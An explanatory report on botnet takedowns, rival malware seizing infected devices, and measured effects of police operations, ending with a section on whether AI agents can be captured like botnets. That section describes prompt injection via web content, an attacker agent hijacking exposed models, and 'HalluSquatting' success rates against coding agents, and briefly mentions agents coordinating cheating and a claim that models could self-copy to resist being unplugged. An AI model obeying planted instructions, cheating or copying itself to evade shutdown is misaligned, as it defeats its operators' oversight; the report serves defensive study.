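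Hostile states could copy the practice without stealing any tools. They could enter foreign computers, claim to be removing malware, and cite Emotet or Qakbot as a precedent. Supporters of these takedowns can reply that such states already break into computers without asking a court, and that US warrants set out what the police may do and later become public. But a foreign owner has no say in a US or German court, and another government could issue its own warrant. Limiting orders to domestic computers, as the FBI did with Snake, answers the objection better than pointing to a warrant does.

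### Has anyone come to harm?

No official account of these operations reports that a command damaged a victim's computer. This is only moderately reassuring, because the accounts describe tests beforehand but no checks on the machines afterwards. An owner who did not know about the infection would also be unlikely to connect a later crash with the police.

Outside analysts found mistakes in both of the police files they examined closely. The Emotet file failed to move itself as intended, and the Qakbot uninstaller would crash on some older versions of Windows. Neither mistake is known to have harmed anyone, but both got through the authorities' checks. A similar mistake in code that deleted files or changed system settings could have been much worse, which is a good reason to keep the code police send to infected computers as simple as possible.

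The clearest documented harm came from blocking Conficker's domain names, which occasionally took an unrelated website offline even though the operation sent the bots no orders.

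## Malware that takes machines from other malware

The police had to get into the operators' servers before they could send a program to Emotet's bots. A rival criminal can skip that step by breaking into the infected computer itself (host capture).

A newcomer typically works in four steps:

1. It enters the machine, often through the weakness that let the first program in.
2. It looks for rivals. It may carry a list of their names, files and start-up entries, or look for behaviour that gives them away, such as taking up nearly all of the processor.
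3. It stops them and, on a PC, deletes whatever would start them again.
4. It closes the entrance, for example by installing a patch or switching off the remote-login service.

Malware that uses a list of names to find rivals can miss one that has changed its name. Searching by behaviour also catches renamed programs, but it may stop a legitimate program that the owner needs. The fourth step largely determines how long the new malware keeps control of the machine.

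### Reasons to remove a rival

Some malware writers have removed other malware with no obvious hope of profit. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, began infecting computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author also set it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia's search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

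Early in 2004 the people who wrote three email worms, Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom, got into a feud and hid insults to each other in their code. Versions of Netsky removed the other two worms, and later versions of Bagle removed Netsky, leaving victims with one worm in place of another. Netsky's author, a German teenager, said the original aim had been to fight Mydoom and Bagle.

By 2010 the motive for removing rival malware could be commercial. SpyEye, a kit for stealing bank details, came with an option to remove Zeus, the best-selling kit of the time. SpyEye's seller wanted Zeus's customers. Both programs could have stolen the same passwords from one computer, but their users would then have been emptying the same bank accounts.

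Programs that mine cryptocurrency have a reason to remove each other, because they earn money by doing calculations and two on the same machine must share its processing power. In 2019, a group known as Pacha, which mined on other people's Linux servers, removed the programs of a competitor called Rocke. Botnets that flood websites with traffic similarly compete for each device's limited internet bandwidth.

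### Household devices and the restart problem

The longest of these contests has been over routers, cameras and other household devices. It began with Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016 and spread by trying a list of common passwords, many of them factory defaults. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) reports that it grew to more than 65,000 devices within a day and more than 600,000 at its peak.

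Once inside a device, Mirai killed the programs that accepted remote logins and took over their ports so that nobody else could log in, as Griffioen explains in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022). It also killed rival malware that it recognised. But Mirai existed only in the device's memory, so a restart removed it and brought back the login service with the same password, leaving the device open to attack again.

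Mirai's creators published its source code in the autumn of 2016, and other criminals soon built their own versions. By late October, the chief security officer of the network company Level 3 was describing "a turf war" over household devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*.

### Measuring the contest

In a study first published in 2020, Griffioen and Doerr measured how often these versions took devices from one another. For six weeks in early 2018, they ran 7,500 honeypots, decoys that looked like poorly protected devices, and recorded 300 million login attempts on them. They also monitored about 65,000 unused internet addresses, where any visitor was probably searching for victims.

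To follow one device from owner to owner, the researchers had to know which version it was running, when the infection began and when it ended:

- **Version:** Each bot sent a test command containing its version's name, such as MIORI or JOSHO.
- **Start:** Mirai chose its targets with a home-made random number generator, which it started from values that included the current time. In theory the starting values held 94 unpredictable bits, but in practice only about 32. A computer could try the possibilities and find the one that matched the bot's traffic, usually within a tenth of a second. That revealed when the bot had started.
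- **End:** When the bot's traffic stopped for longer than expected, the researchers counted the device as clean.

They found 39 versions of Mirai. The original was only the second largest, with 62,235 devices to MIORI's 75,249.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Devices seen | 203,920 |
| Newly infected per day, on average | 27,182 |
| Cleaned per day, on average | 26,757 |
| New infections that hit a previously infected device | 88.5% |
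| Average time until reinfection | 1 day 9 hours |
| Average time until reinfection by the same version | 1.5 hours |
| Devices that another version took over at least once | About 28,000 |
| Devices with two or more versions at once | 8.9% |

The contest between versions of the malware was close to zero-sum, since nearly all new infections hit devices that some version had already infected. Yet only about one device in seven switched from one version to another during the study. Most of the other devices that were infected again got the same version as the time before.

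When an infected device restarted, its previous operator had an advantage over rivals. Mirai's bots reported every working password to the operator's server, so the operator could log straight back in, while a rival first had to find the device and guess the password. Griffioen and Doerr suspected that operators watched for bots that went silent and reinfected them at once, but could not prove it from outside.

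The count of 28,000 is approximate because the researchers identified devices mainly by internet address, and one device may have used several addresses, as with Torpig.

Larger botnets generally found restarted devices sooner because they had more bots searching, but a small botnet could still grow by adding a password that its rivals lacked. The operators of one version, MASUTA, added the factory password of an old video recorder, and their botnet grew from 810 devices in Vietnam to 3,455 in a day. Such an advantage was hard to keep because operators, mostly those of smaller botnets, copied passwords from one another.

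Operators also lost devices through poor programming. On one provider's network, devices infected with MASUTA restarted after 32 minutes on average and those with MIORI after 106 minutes. The researchers suspected that the malware was crashing them. Most versions had also inherited a mistake from Mirai, which searched for victims on two login ports but closed only one. A device that used the other port stayed open to rivals while the bot was running. The researchers never found another version running beside MASUTA or SORA, so the developers of those two seem to have corrected the mistake.

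### Hajime

Hajime, which also appeared in 2016, targeted many of the same devices as Mirai. Its bots received orders through BitTorrent's public directory (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime*, 2019). Symantec reported in 2017 that Hajime blocked several of the ports that Mirai and similar programs used. Hajime also displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems. Symantec found no function for attacking websites, though the author could have added one at any time.

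Hajime's bots accepted only messages signed with the author's key, but that did not protect the devices. Like Mirai, Hajime ran only in memory, so a restart removed it along with its port blocks, and the next program to reach the device could infect it. On the network where MASUTA and MIORI did so badly, Hajime's infections lasted nine times as long as the average.

Every 16 minutes for four months, Herwig and colleagues listed the Hajime bots that appeared in the BitTorrent directory. They also contacted the bots directly and collected more than 10.5 million distinct identifying keys. There were probably far fewer devices than keys, because a bot that starts afresh after each restart is likely to make a new key. The researchers found that devices joined and left the botnet frequently, and that a new way of breaking into devices could enlarge it quickly.

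*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), which tracked Hajime and a newer botnet called Mozi for more than eight months, compares the earlier contest to a game of "king of the hill". It also found that by 2023 the most popular versions of Mirai had very little in common with one another, so the 2018 figures may not describe later botnets well.

### Who took Rapper Bot's devices?

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, a botnet that customers hired to flood websites with traffic, and authorities seized its control servers. Several network specialists have since said that a rival botnet, Aisuru, took over many of the devices it had infected.

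Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, gave the only specific figures. *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* (McMillan, 2025) reports that the seizure of Rapper Bot freed as many as 95,000 devices and that, by Menscher's account, Aisuru took more than a quarter of them. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the remaining botnets had divided up Rapper Bot's devices. Chris Formosa of Lumen, another network company, told CyberScoop that the seizure had "paved the way" for Aisuru (*Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*).

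Specialists at three companies that monitor attack traffic have reported that Aisuru took devices from Rapper Bot, so it very likely did. The number of devices it took is less certain, because none of the three reports explains how anyone traced a device from one botnet to the other.

The freed devices also account for only part of Aisuru's growth. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets after large-scale C2* (2026) reports that Lumen's researchers saw Aisuru's daily average rise from about 50,000 active bots to 200,000 within weeks. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, or 16% of that increase. Even if Aisuru had taken all 95,000, another 55,000 would have had to come from elsewhere. This comparison is rough, since Google and Lumen may have counted differently. Aisuru did have other sources. KrebsOnSecurity cites a report by the Chinese security company XLab that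 one of Aisuru's operators had broken into a router maker's update server that April.

The link between the freed devices and Aisuru's record attacks is weaker still. Menscher said Aisuru immediately used the devices in attacks that were "breaking records", and on 1 September the internet company Cloudflare announced a record attack of 11.5 terabits per second. But according to KrebsOnSecurity, Aisuru had already launched an attack of more than 11 terabits in May, three months before the action against Rapper Bot. Aisuru's far larger attacks, of 22 and then nearly 30 terabits, came in late September and October.

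The 2018 study suggests why seizing a botnet's servers helps its rivals. Operators usually regained a restarted device within hours because they already had its password. Once the police hold the server, the old botnet's operators can't log back in. The old bot may block other malware for a while, but after the next restart anyone can take over the device. Dobbins said that even a cleaned device is generally infected again "within minutes of being plugged back in". That is much faster than the 2018 average of 33 hours, but Dobbins gave no measurements.

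### The action of March 2026

Aisuru's operators soon found a better source of devices than their rivals' botnets. In the autumn of 2025 they used Aisuru to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could reach devices inside home networks that an ordinary internet scan doesn't detect. Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy services, which let customers send traffic through other people's home connections. The security company Synthient estimated that Kimwolf took over more than two million unofficial Android TV boxes. Formosa described them as an "untapped population" that no other botnet had been able to reach.

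Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf exploited on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat. But several new botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Their operators had infected more than three million devices in all, according to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. US investigators seized domain names and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the suspected operators. The department said the aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications and prevent further infections, but did not mention removing malware from the devices or repairing them.

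The security company Bitsight, which was monitoring the orders sent by Aisuru's servers, reports in *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* that they had been sending an average of 1,559 attack orders a day. The number fell to zero overnight, and Bitsight saw no more attack orders until mid-April. After that the average was 521 a day, about a third of the earlier rate. These figures show that the action reduced Aisuru's attacks, but they don't measure how many devices the botnet lost, because a single order can go to any number of bots.

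In late June the operators again tried to infect devices. They ordered Aisuru's bots to look for a maintenance interface that many Android devices leave open, and to install a program that relays other people's traffic. A week later Bitsight recorded the same attempt from Kimwolf.

Other criminals also wanted such devices. On 18 March, the day before the police action, researchers at the network company Nokia reported a new Mirai-based botnet spreading to Android TV boxes through the same interface. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* cites this as a sign that takedowns rarely remove the underlying problem. The new botnet may well have picked up some of the three million devices, but neither the Justice Department nor Bitsight has published a figure for how many moved to another botnet.

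### Freed but not repaired

If the police cut off a bot but leave the device vulnerable, another attacker can take it over. A takedown may then move devices to the most active remaining botnet, as seems to have happened in 2025. Takedowns can still be worth doing. The March 2026 action cut Aisuru's attack orders by two thirds for months, and charging operators may deter others.

The risk of reinfection depends on how the machine was first infected. Emotet reached PCs through email attachments, so after the police removed it, another criminal using that method would have had to trick the user again. Any botnet that searches the internet can find a camera with a factory password and log in without tricking the owner, even if the camera has just restarted and is clean.

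Repair means changing the device's password, updating its software or replacing the device. Owners rarely know they need to do this, and some devices no longer receive updates. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found in *Mirai and Its Heirs* that attackers still widely exploit default passwords nearly ten years after Mirai's code became public.

Whoever takes over an infected machine could block the route the malware used to get in, instead of waiting for the owner to do it. The FBI did this temporarily on routers infected with Moobot. The Welchia worm went further by installing a patch, but caused considerable disruption in the process. Blocking the route also requires more control over the device than seizing a server does, so it raises the same legal questions that made police cautious about sending any commands to infected machines.

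### What rivals need and what police need

A rival criminal needs only a way into the device and a way to stop whatever is already running there, without the keys, knowledge of the protocol or legal authority that the police needed for Emotet and Qakbot.

The police could reach a whole botnet through a few servers, whereas a rival has to take over each machine separately. Automation makes this fast, as it did on Mirai's first day, but it doesn't guarantee a complete takeover. In 2018 no version of Mirai drove out all the others. A rival gets only the machines that have a weakness it can exploit and that its bots find. The old operator keeps the rest and can use them to search for the lost ones.

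Rivals may also occasionally take over a botnet's control system, as police do. Kimwolf's operators claimed to have hacked Badbox 2.0, a botnet of Android devices, many of them infected before they were sold. In *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?*, KrebsOnSecurity was sceptical at first but took the claim more seriously after investigating email addresses in a screenshot that supposedly showed the break-in. If the claim is true and the access let them send programs to the bots, Kimwolf's operators could have taken all of Badbox's devices at once.

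## How long a capture lasts: operators who rebuilt

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than seven months after the police program had disabled itself on the machines it had captured. The operators built a second botnet and, as far as anyone has reported, never got the captured bots back.

Seizing a botnet can mean taking its existing bots, the means of making new ones, or the people who run it. Those means include the malware's code, the servers, the money to rent more, and a way into new computers. Those who seized Emotet took the bots and many of the servers, but the operators kept enough to start again.

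Some captures end sooner because the operator retakes the same bots, as Torpig's operators did through Mebroot. Defenders took over the Mariposa botnet's control servers in December 2009. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues) reports that its operators soon regained control and used the botnet to flood several internet providers with traffic. The capture of Conficker lasted much longer. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examines the machines reporting to a Conficker sinkhole six years after the outbreak.

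### Emotet's second botnet

On the evening of 14 November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot began downloading an unfamiliar file. The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) reported that someone had compiled the file 36 minutes before its analysts first saw it, and that it behaved like Emotet. By the next day the new bots were sending spam. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) reported seeing no new Emotet between the January takedown and that November.

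Emotet had once installed TrickBot on its victims' computers. Now TrickBot's operators installed Emotet on machines they had already infected. Some of those machines may still have had TrickBot from the original Emotet, since the police had removed only Emotet, but nobody has shown this. Immunity's *Daily Diary #390* notes that TrickBot had itself come back from a disruption in October 2020.

According to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, the security company AdvIntel thought the Conti ransomware group had pushed for Emotet's return because Emotet had given it access to victims. If so, Emotet's operators also still had their customers.

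They changed the design in several ways:

- The bots now carried two public keys, one for encryption and one for checking signatures.
- They sent their traffic over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic.
- There were two separate groups of bots, according to Unit 42, instead of three.
- Infected PCs apparently no longer served as relays.
- New modules collected details of each computer, which helped the operators tell real victims from researchers' decoys.

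The new version's separate signing key would have given little protection against another police takeover if the control servers signed orders automatically. The old version used a single key to encrypt and validate its traffic, according to *Emotet Redux* (2022), a report by Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs. This suggests that the police file of January 2021 also had to pass some check.

Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 bots in the rebuilt Emotet botnet, across 179 countries, between November 2021 and early March 2022, though significant growth began only in January. A fair comparison is with the roughly 50,000 machines that police redirected in 2021 rather than the inflated total of 1.6 million, and by that measure the rebuilt botnet was at least as large as the captured one. But it had fewer bots online each day than Emotet at its height. The daily count fell to 2,855 after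 4 March, then began to recover.

The second Emotet also did much the same things as the first. From March 2022, Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* recorded more than 300,000 stolen email logins and spam sent to more than 3 million email addresses. The bots were again installing other criminals' malware, including Qakbot.

### What seems to have stopped it

Emotet spread mainly through Word and Excel files containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. In July 2022 Microsoft blocked macros by default in files from the internet, and Emotet infections dropped sharply, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023), the blog of the security company ESET.

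The operators tried three campaigns in March 2023. The first used Word files with macros, which most recipients could no longer run. The second hid a script behind a fake button in a OneNote file, and the third sent false US tax forms. The botnet was quiet from early April.

ESET could not tell whether the operators were taking a break, had failed to find a new way into computers or had sold the botnet. There were rumours of a sale in January 2023. A later update added a debugging log that a programmer who did not fully understand the code might need.

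Emotet was still silent in mid-2024, according to a news report republished by Vulners, and it is not among the malware named in accounts of the main police actions of 2026. The earlier police operation had stopped it for nearly ten months. If Microsoft's macro block was the main cause of the later silence, it has had a longer effect than the capture of the botnet did, because it took away the operators' usual way of infecting new machines.

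The developer may still be free. Ukrainian police arrested some of those involved in January 2021, but Dark Reading reported that in 2024 investigators were still trying to identify the developer, whom they called "Odd".

### Qakbot's operators without their botnet

When the FBI captured Qakbot's bots in August 2023, authorities also seized more than 170 bitcoin and over $4 million in dollar-pegged digital tokens, but they announced no arrests. By December new samples of Qakbot had appeared. According to The Hacker News, the security company Zscaler described a 64-bit program with a different encryption method, so somebody still had the code and was working on it.

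No published count suggests that these samples grew into another large botnet. The alleged leader's group seems to have changed its methods instead. The Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* describes charges against Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, which were unsealed in May 2025 and have not yet been tested in court. According to the indictment, the group turned to "spam bomb" attacks, in which its members tricked employees into giving them access to company computers, and continued them until at least January 2025. The group also allegedly installed Black Basta and Cactus ransomware.

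In April 2025 the FBI seized another 30 bitcoin and more than $700,000 in tokens. The department valued everything it had taken from Gallyamov at over $24 million and asked a court to let it keep the money to repay victims.

Tricking employees one company at a time probably reaches far fewer computers than a botnet does. But a ransomware group needs only a few victims who can pay, so losing so many bots may have hurt the group less than one would expect.

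| | Torpig, 2009 | Emotet, 2021 | Qakbot, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bots | Held for ten days | Redirected, then cleaned | Shut down where the FBI could reach them |
| Means of making more | Left with the operators | Servers taken, but not the code or TrickBot's help | Servers and money taken, but not the code |
| People | No arrests | Some arrests, but the developer unidentified | No arrests announced |
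| What followed | Operators retook the same bots | A new botnet after nearly ten months | New samples within four months, then attacks by other methods |

Only Torpig's operators undid the capture. Emotet's operators started again with new infections and new keys, and Qakbot's alleged leader continued largely without a botnet. Their later crimes matter greatly for judging police policy, but they do not show that the original bots had resisted capture.

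Arresting the right people may end a botnet. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* presumed the spam botnet Mega-D dead after the FBI arrested its alleged head in December 2010. It contrasted Mega-D with Zeus, a kit that anyone could buy. Police could close one buyer's botnet or arrest the buyer, but the other buyers' botnets would keep running.

### Spam before and after twelve takedowns

Individual cases are a poor guide to how well takedowns usually work, since people remember the famous comebacks. Edwards and colleagues looked for a general answer in 127 billion spam messages, sent over ten years to a domain that existed only to attract spam. They traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and measured the share of the providers' customers whose internet addresses were sending spam.

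They built a model that predicted each week's level from the previous week's and from factors such as national income. For each of 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013, they added a coefficient (β) for the week of the takedown and for each of the following six weeks. The total change was then

e^(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1.

If the coefficients add up to 0.76, for example, spam has risen by 114%. These are seven of the 12 results:

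| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo (a hosting company), 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Waledac, 2010 | Communications cut | No significant change | −3.5% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Servers seized, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Kelihos, 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Grum, 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
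| Virut, 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Spam fell in the first week after six of the 12 takedowns, but it fell over the full period only after the Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock takedowns. The two larger falls both followed the physical seizure of servers. Two cases are weak evidence, and the Bredolab result also includes the effect of a spam business shutting itself down four weeks earlier.

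The increases are harder to interpret. Cutting off Virut probably did not double the world's spam. The model counts anything unusual in those weeks as an effect of the takedown, and spam levels were erratic. One Pakistani provider's level rose more than 800-fold in a week. All the data also came from one spam trap, which may have received spam from only some of the gangs.

Total spam is a bad test of whether a botnet has been captured. Researchers isolated the bots in the Kelihos botnet in September 2011, yet worldwide spam was nearly a third higher six weeks later. Other botnets must have been sending the additional spam, or the Kelihos operators had already begun to rebuild.

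### Where the activity goes

After a takedown, the botnet's customers may rent another botnet, and rival operators may infect the machines it lost. Total botnet activity then hardly changes, even though activity on the captured botnet falls almost to nothing.

The clearest measurements come from websites that sell attacks on other websites for a few dollars a month. Some of these services use botnets. On 14 December 2022 police seized the domains of the 48 largest, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and logged visits to the seized domains (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025). Twenty-five of the services came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly identical names.

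Most visitors did not follow the operators to their new domains, which received 80 to 90% less traffic than the old ones had. Yet the total number of attacks fell by only 20 to 40%, and the effect lasted at most about six weeks. Part of the difference must come from attacks that never depended on these services, but many customers probably switched to other services. A quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized domain also tried at least one other seized domain.

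Botnets may move between countries after a takedown. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, Edwards and colleagues found less spam from South America and more from the rest of the world. They suggest that operators who lose machines in one region look for vulnerable ones elsewhere, but did not test this.

Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, measured how malware reached new machines. For one day a week over a year from October 2015, they examined what 12 million users of Symantec's security software had downloaded. Three malware families faced police action during that time:

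- **Dridex**, which stole bank details, used more and more servers while police were running a sinkhole against it for 60 days. The operators may have been retaliating, or the sinkhole may have covered different servers from those spreading the malware.
- **Dorkbot**, which stole data and installed other malware, showed a sharp but brief drop in server activity after a seizure.
- **Upatre**, a loader, declined for several weeks after Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, the malware it usually installed. From April 2016 it spread through a new set of domains.

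Ife and colleagues could not establish whether the police had caused any of these changes, but their data show that an operator can keep infecting new machines while police hold some of the old ones.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have tried to make rebuilding harder through Operation Endgame, which targets several kinds of malware at once, along with the people and money behind them. Its first targets included TrickBot, which had helped revive Emotet.

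Fortune (2024) reported the results of the first action, and Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reported those of the second. The 2026 figures come from Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

| Action | Reported results |
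|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four arrests, over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains |
| May 2025 | 20 arrest warrants, over 300 servers, over €3 million in cryptocurrency |
| June 2026 | 326 servers, 142 domains |
| November 2026 | 235 servers, 257 domains |

These totals measure only what the police seized, so they don't show how much crime fell afterwards. Some targets came back. DanaBot had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Police acted against StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026 and took down another 102 servers linked to it five months later.

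StealC was hard to eliminate because its customers ran their own servers. CyberInsider reports that ESET identified 73 separate groups of StealC servers and 53 for Amadey, a similar program. Taking one customer's servers may capture that customer's bots, but it doesn't affect other customers' bots, and the developers can still sell the program.

Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that criminals often switched loaders after the 2024 action. Latrodectus spread further, and two newer loaders, MintsLoader and CastleLoader, became more common. The action therefore probably hurt the loaders it targeted, but their customers found replacements.

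### Are takedowns worth repeating?

Critics say takedowns bring only temporary relief, and even supporters largely accept this. After the Grum takedown in 2012, a writer for Microsoft said nobody in the security industry thought the effects would last forever. The same article quoted a researcher who argued that Grum's operators would have to start from scratch, because the bots could not switch to a new server. Worldwide spam rose even though the operators had lost their bots.

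Supporters also argue that takedowns cost criminals money and make them distrust one another. Before the seizures of December 2022, British police set up fake attack-for-hire sites that showed warnings to customers who registered. Vu and colleagues found from online discussions that customers felt less safe and that some operators had left the business. The police now try something similar with ransomware gangs, using the Operation Endgame website to ask readers, in Russian, who is hiding the biggest secret.

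There is less evidence that this works on such gangs. Customers of attack-for-hire sites are often young and unskilled, and may be easier to frighten than people who have made millions. Even the operators of those sites adapted. When police seized 11 of the sites in May 2023, all 11 returned, and the effect on the number of attacks was minimal. Operators typically needed two hours to get a newly bought domain working, down from eight after the first seizures.

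The critics are probably right about the total amount of crime, which usually recovered within about six weeks in both the spam and the attack-for-hire studies. The supporters have a stronger case about particular groups. Emotet's operators lost nearly ten months, and Qakbot's lost a botnet they had spent some fifteen years developing. Nobody has yet worked out whether such losses justify the cost of the police operations, some of which take years to prepare.

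## Do the botnet cases show that AI agents can be captured?

People have taken over botnets through the meeting point, the update server and the infected machine. The same methods might work on AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to decide what to do next, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. One company can run thousands of copies of an agent on different machines, much as a botnet operator runs bots.

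The argument that botnets are a precedent for such agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents spread over many machines need a shared channel for their orders, their updates or the model they run on.
2. Whoever controls that channel can isolate the agents or command them.
3. Copies of an agent share its flaws, so a method that works on one works on all.
4. Therefore, spreading agents over many machines protects them from destruction but not from capture.

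The "or" in the second premise matters because isolating agents is different from commanding them. Conficker's defenders could isolate millions of bots but could not command any of them, and isolation achieves much less against agents that can keep working on their own. The conclusion also overstates how well distribution protects agents from destruction. Emotet's bots ran on computers all over the world, yet police used a single file to disable about 50,000 of them on one day. Being spread out protects agents from someone who has to remove them one machine at a time, but not from a captor who can order them all to delete themselves.

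### What AI agents depend on

An ordinary bot's whole program is on the infected machine, so it can often keep executing its last command after it loses its command channel. An AI agent usually calls a model on somebody else's servers before every step, and it cannot choose the next step without that model.

Attackers' own agents can also depend on outside services that could cut them off. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an agent that took orders through the messaging service Telegram, ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reportedly hid its traffic behind a relay. Telegram, the relay's owner and whoever hosted the model could each have interrupted it. A Windows botnet called x47.c relies less on an outside model. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it uses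 xAI's Grok model to choose among actions its developers had already programmed. If xAI blocked it, the bots would lose that help but could probably still do the rest of their work.

For convenience, many companies send all their agents' requests to outside models through one shared server, called a gateway, which the security company Darktrace describes as "a single control point". In June 2026, Darktrace saw signs of cryptocurrency mining on a machine that seemed to be such a gateway. The intruder had captured a machine that many agents may have relied on, but apparently wanted only its computing power.

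Agents may even improvise a communication channel. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) mentions researchers who found agents, which they suspected were OpenAI's, using a German-language wiki to coordinate cheating.

The first premise fails for an agent that keeps its model on its own machine and already has a long task. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes two opposing views of how capable such an agent could be. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that humans could not "unplug" a leading model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres.

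Tait's answer is convincing for the most capable models, which could not run on the household cameras and old PCs that make up most botnets. But it does not cover smaller models, which need far less hardware and which anyone can download. The premise that agents need a channel therefore holds best for the most capable ones, since a weaker agent can work without one.

### What the holder of a channel can do

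A bot obeys a short list of commands and ignores everything else it receives. An AI agent receives its commands as text, and it also reads web pages, emails and files as text, so it can mistake something it reads for a command. A signature check can protect an AI agent's updates, as it protected Conficker's, but an agent that browses the web cannot require every page to be signed.

An outsider who controls a channel may still not control the agents that use it. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, became popular in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that the code the site sent to every visitor contained a key to the forum's main database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* calls it a "single point of failure". According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read and change everything in the database, including 1.5 million tokens,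 which are passwords that let a program use an account.

An outsider with those tokens could have edited posts and impersonated any agent on the forum, as Particle News points out. That would have captured the agents' accounts, but the agents themselves ran elsewhere, and the database gave no direct control over them or their machines. An intruder could have planted instructions in posts that the agents would read, but some agents might have ignored them.

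No intruder is known to have tried this. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of Wiz's report, and SiliconANGLE (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it first. The number of agents is also less impressive than it looks. Wiz counted about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, nearly 90 each, and Moltbook had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script. Wiz described the network as largely "humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

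In October 2026, Symantec reported on an agent that takes over other people's models. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and that summer the agent's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent was instructed to search the internet for exposed models and use them to run attacks of up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It had about 74 tools, including some for managing a botnet.

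This agent captures either a host (a model server that its owner left open) or an account (when it uses a stolen key to a paid service). The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous. The evidence is limited to the agent's design and one contact with a decoy. The decoy ran none of the attackers' tools, and neither Poireault nor Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, gives a count of real victims.

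The design also leaves the attackers' own agent open to capture. According to Markovic, Symantec found that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack", while the attackers' software carries out the model's instructions. Whoever runs the model therefore controls the agent, so a defender could in principle set up a decoy that tells it to do nothing or to report back. Torpig's bots had the same weakness, since they accepted any server that replied in the right format. Symantec did not report trying this, and careful attackers could reduce the risk by comparing answers from several models.

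### One method for many agents

Copies of a program share its flaws, but AI agents from different companies can also have flaws in common. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks an agent to download a software project and gives only the project's name. The agent also needs the owner's name, and its model often makes one up. An outsider who has already claimed the invented name can then decide what the agent downloads, including text that the agent may treat as instructions. Spira and colleagues call this "HalluSquatting", from "hallucination", meaning something a model invents, and "squatting", meaning registering a name in the hope that others will look for it.

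The method works on many agents because different models tend to invent the same names. For recent popular projects, the models got the owner wrong 92% of the time. The researchers then tested nine products, six of them programming assistants and three general assistants. These are some of the results from the tests in which the planted text tried to make the agent run code:

| Product and model | Trials | Downloaded the planted material | Ran the outsider's code |
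|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

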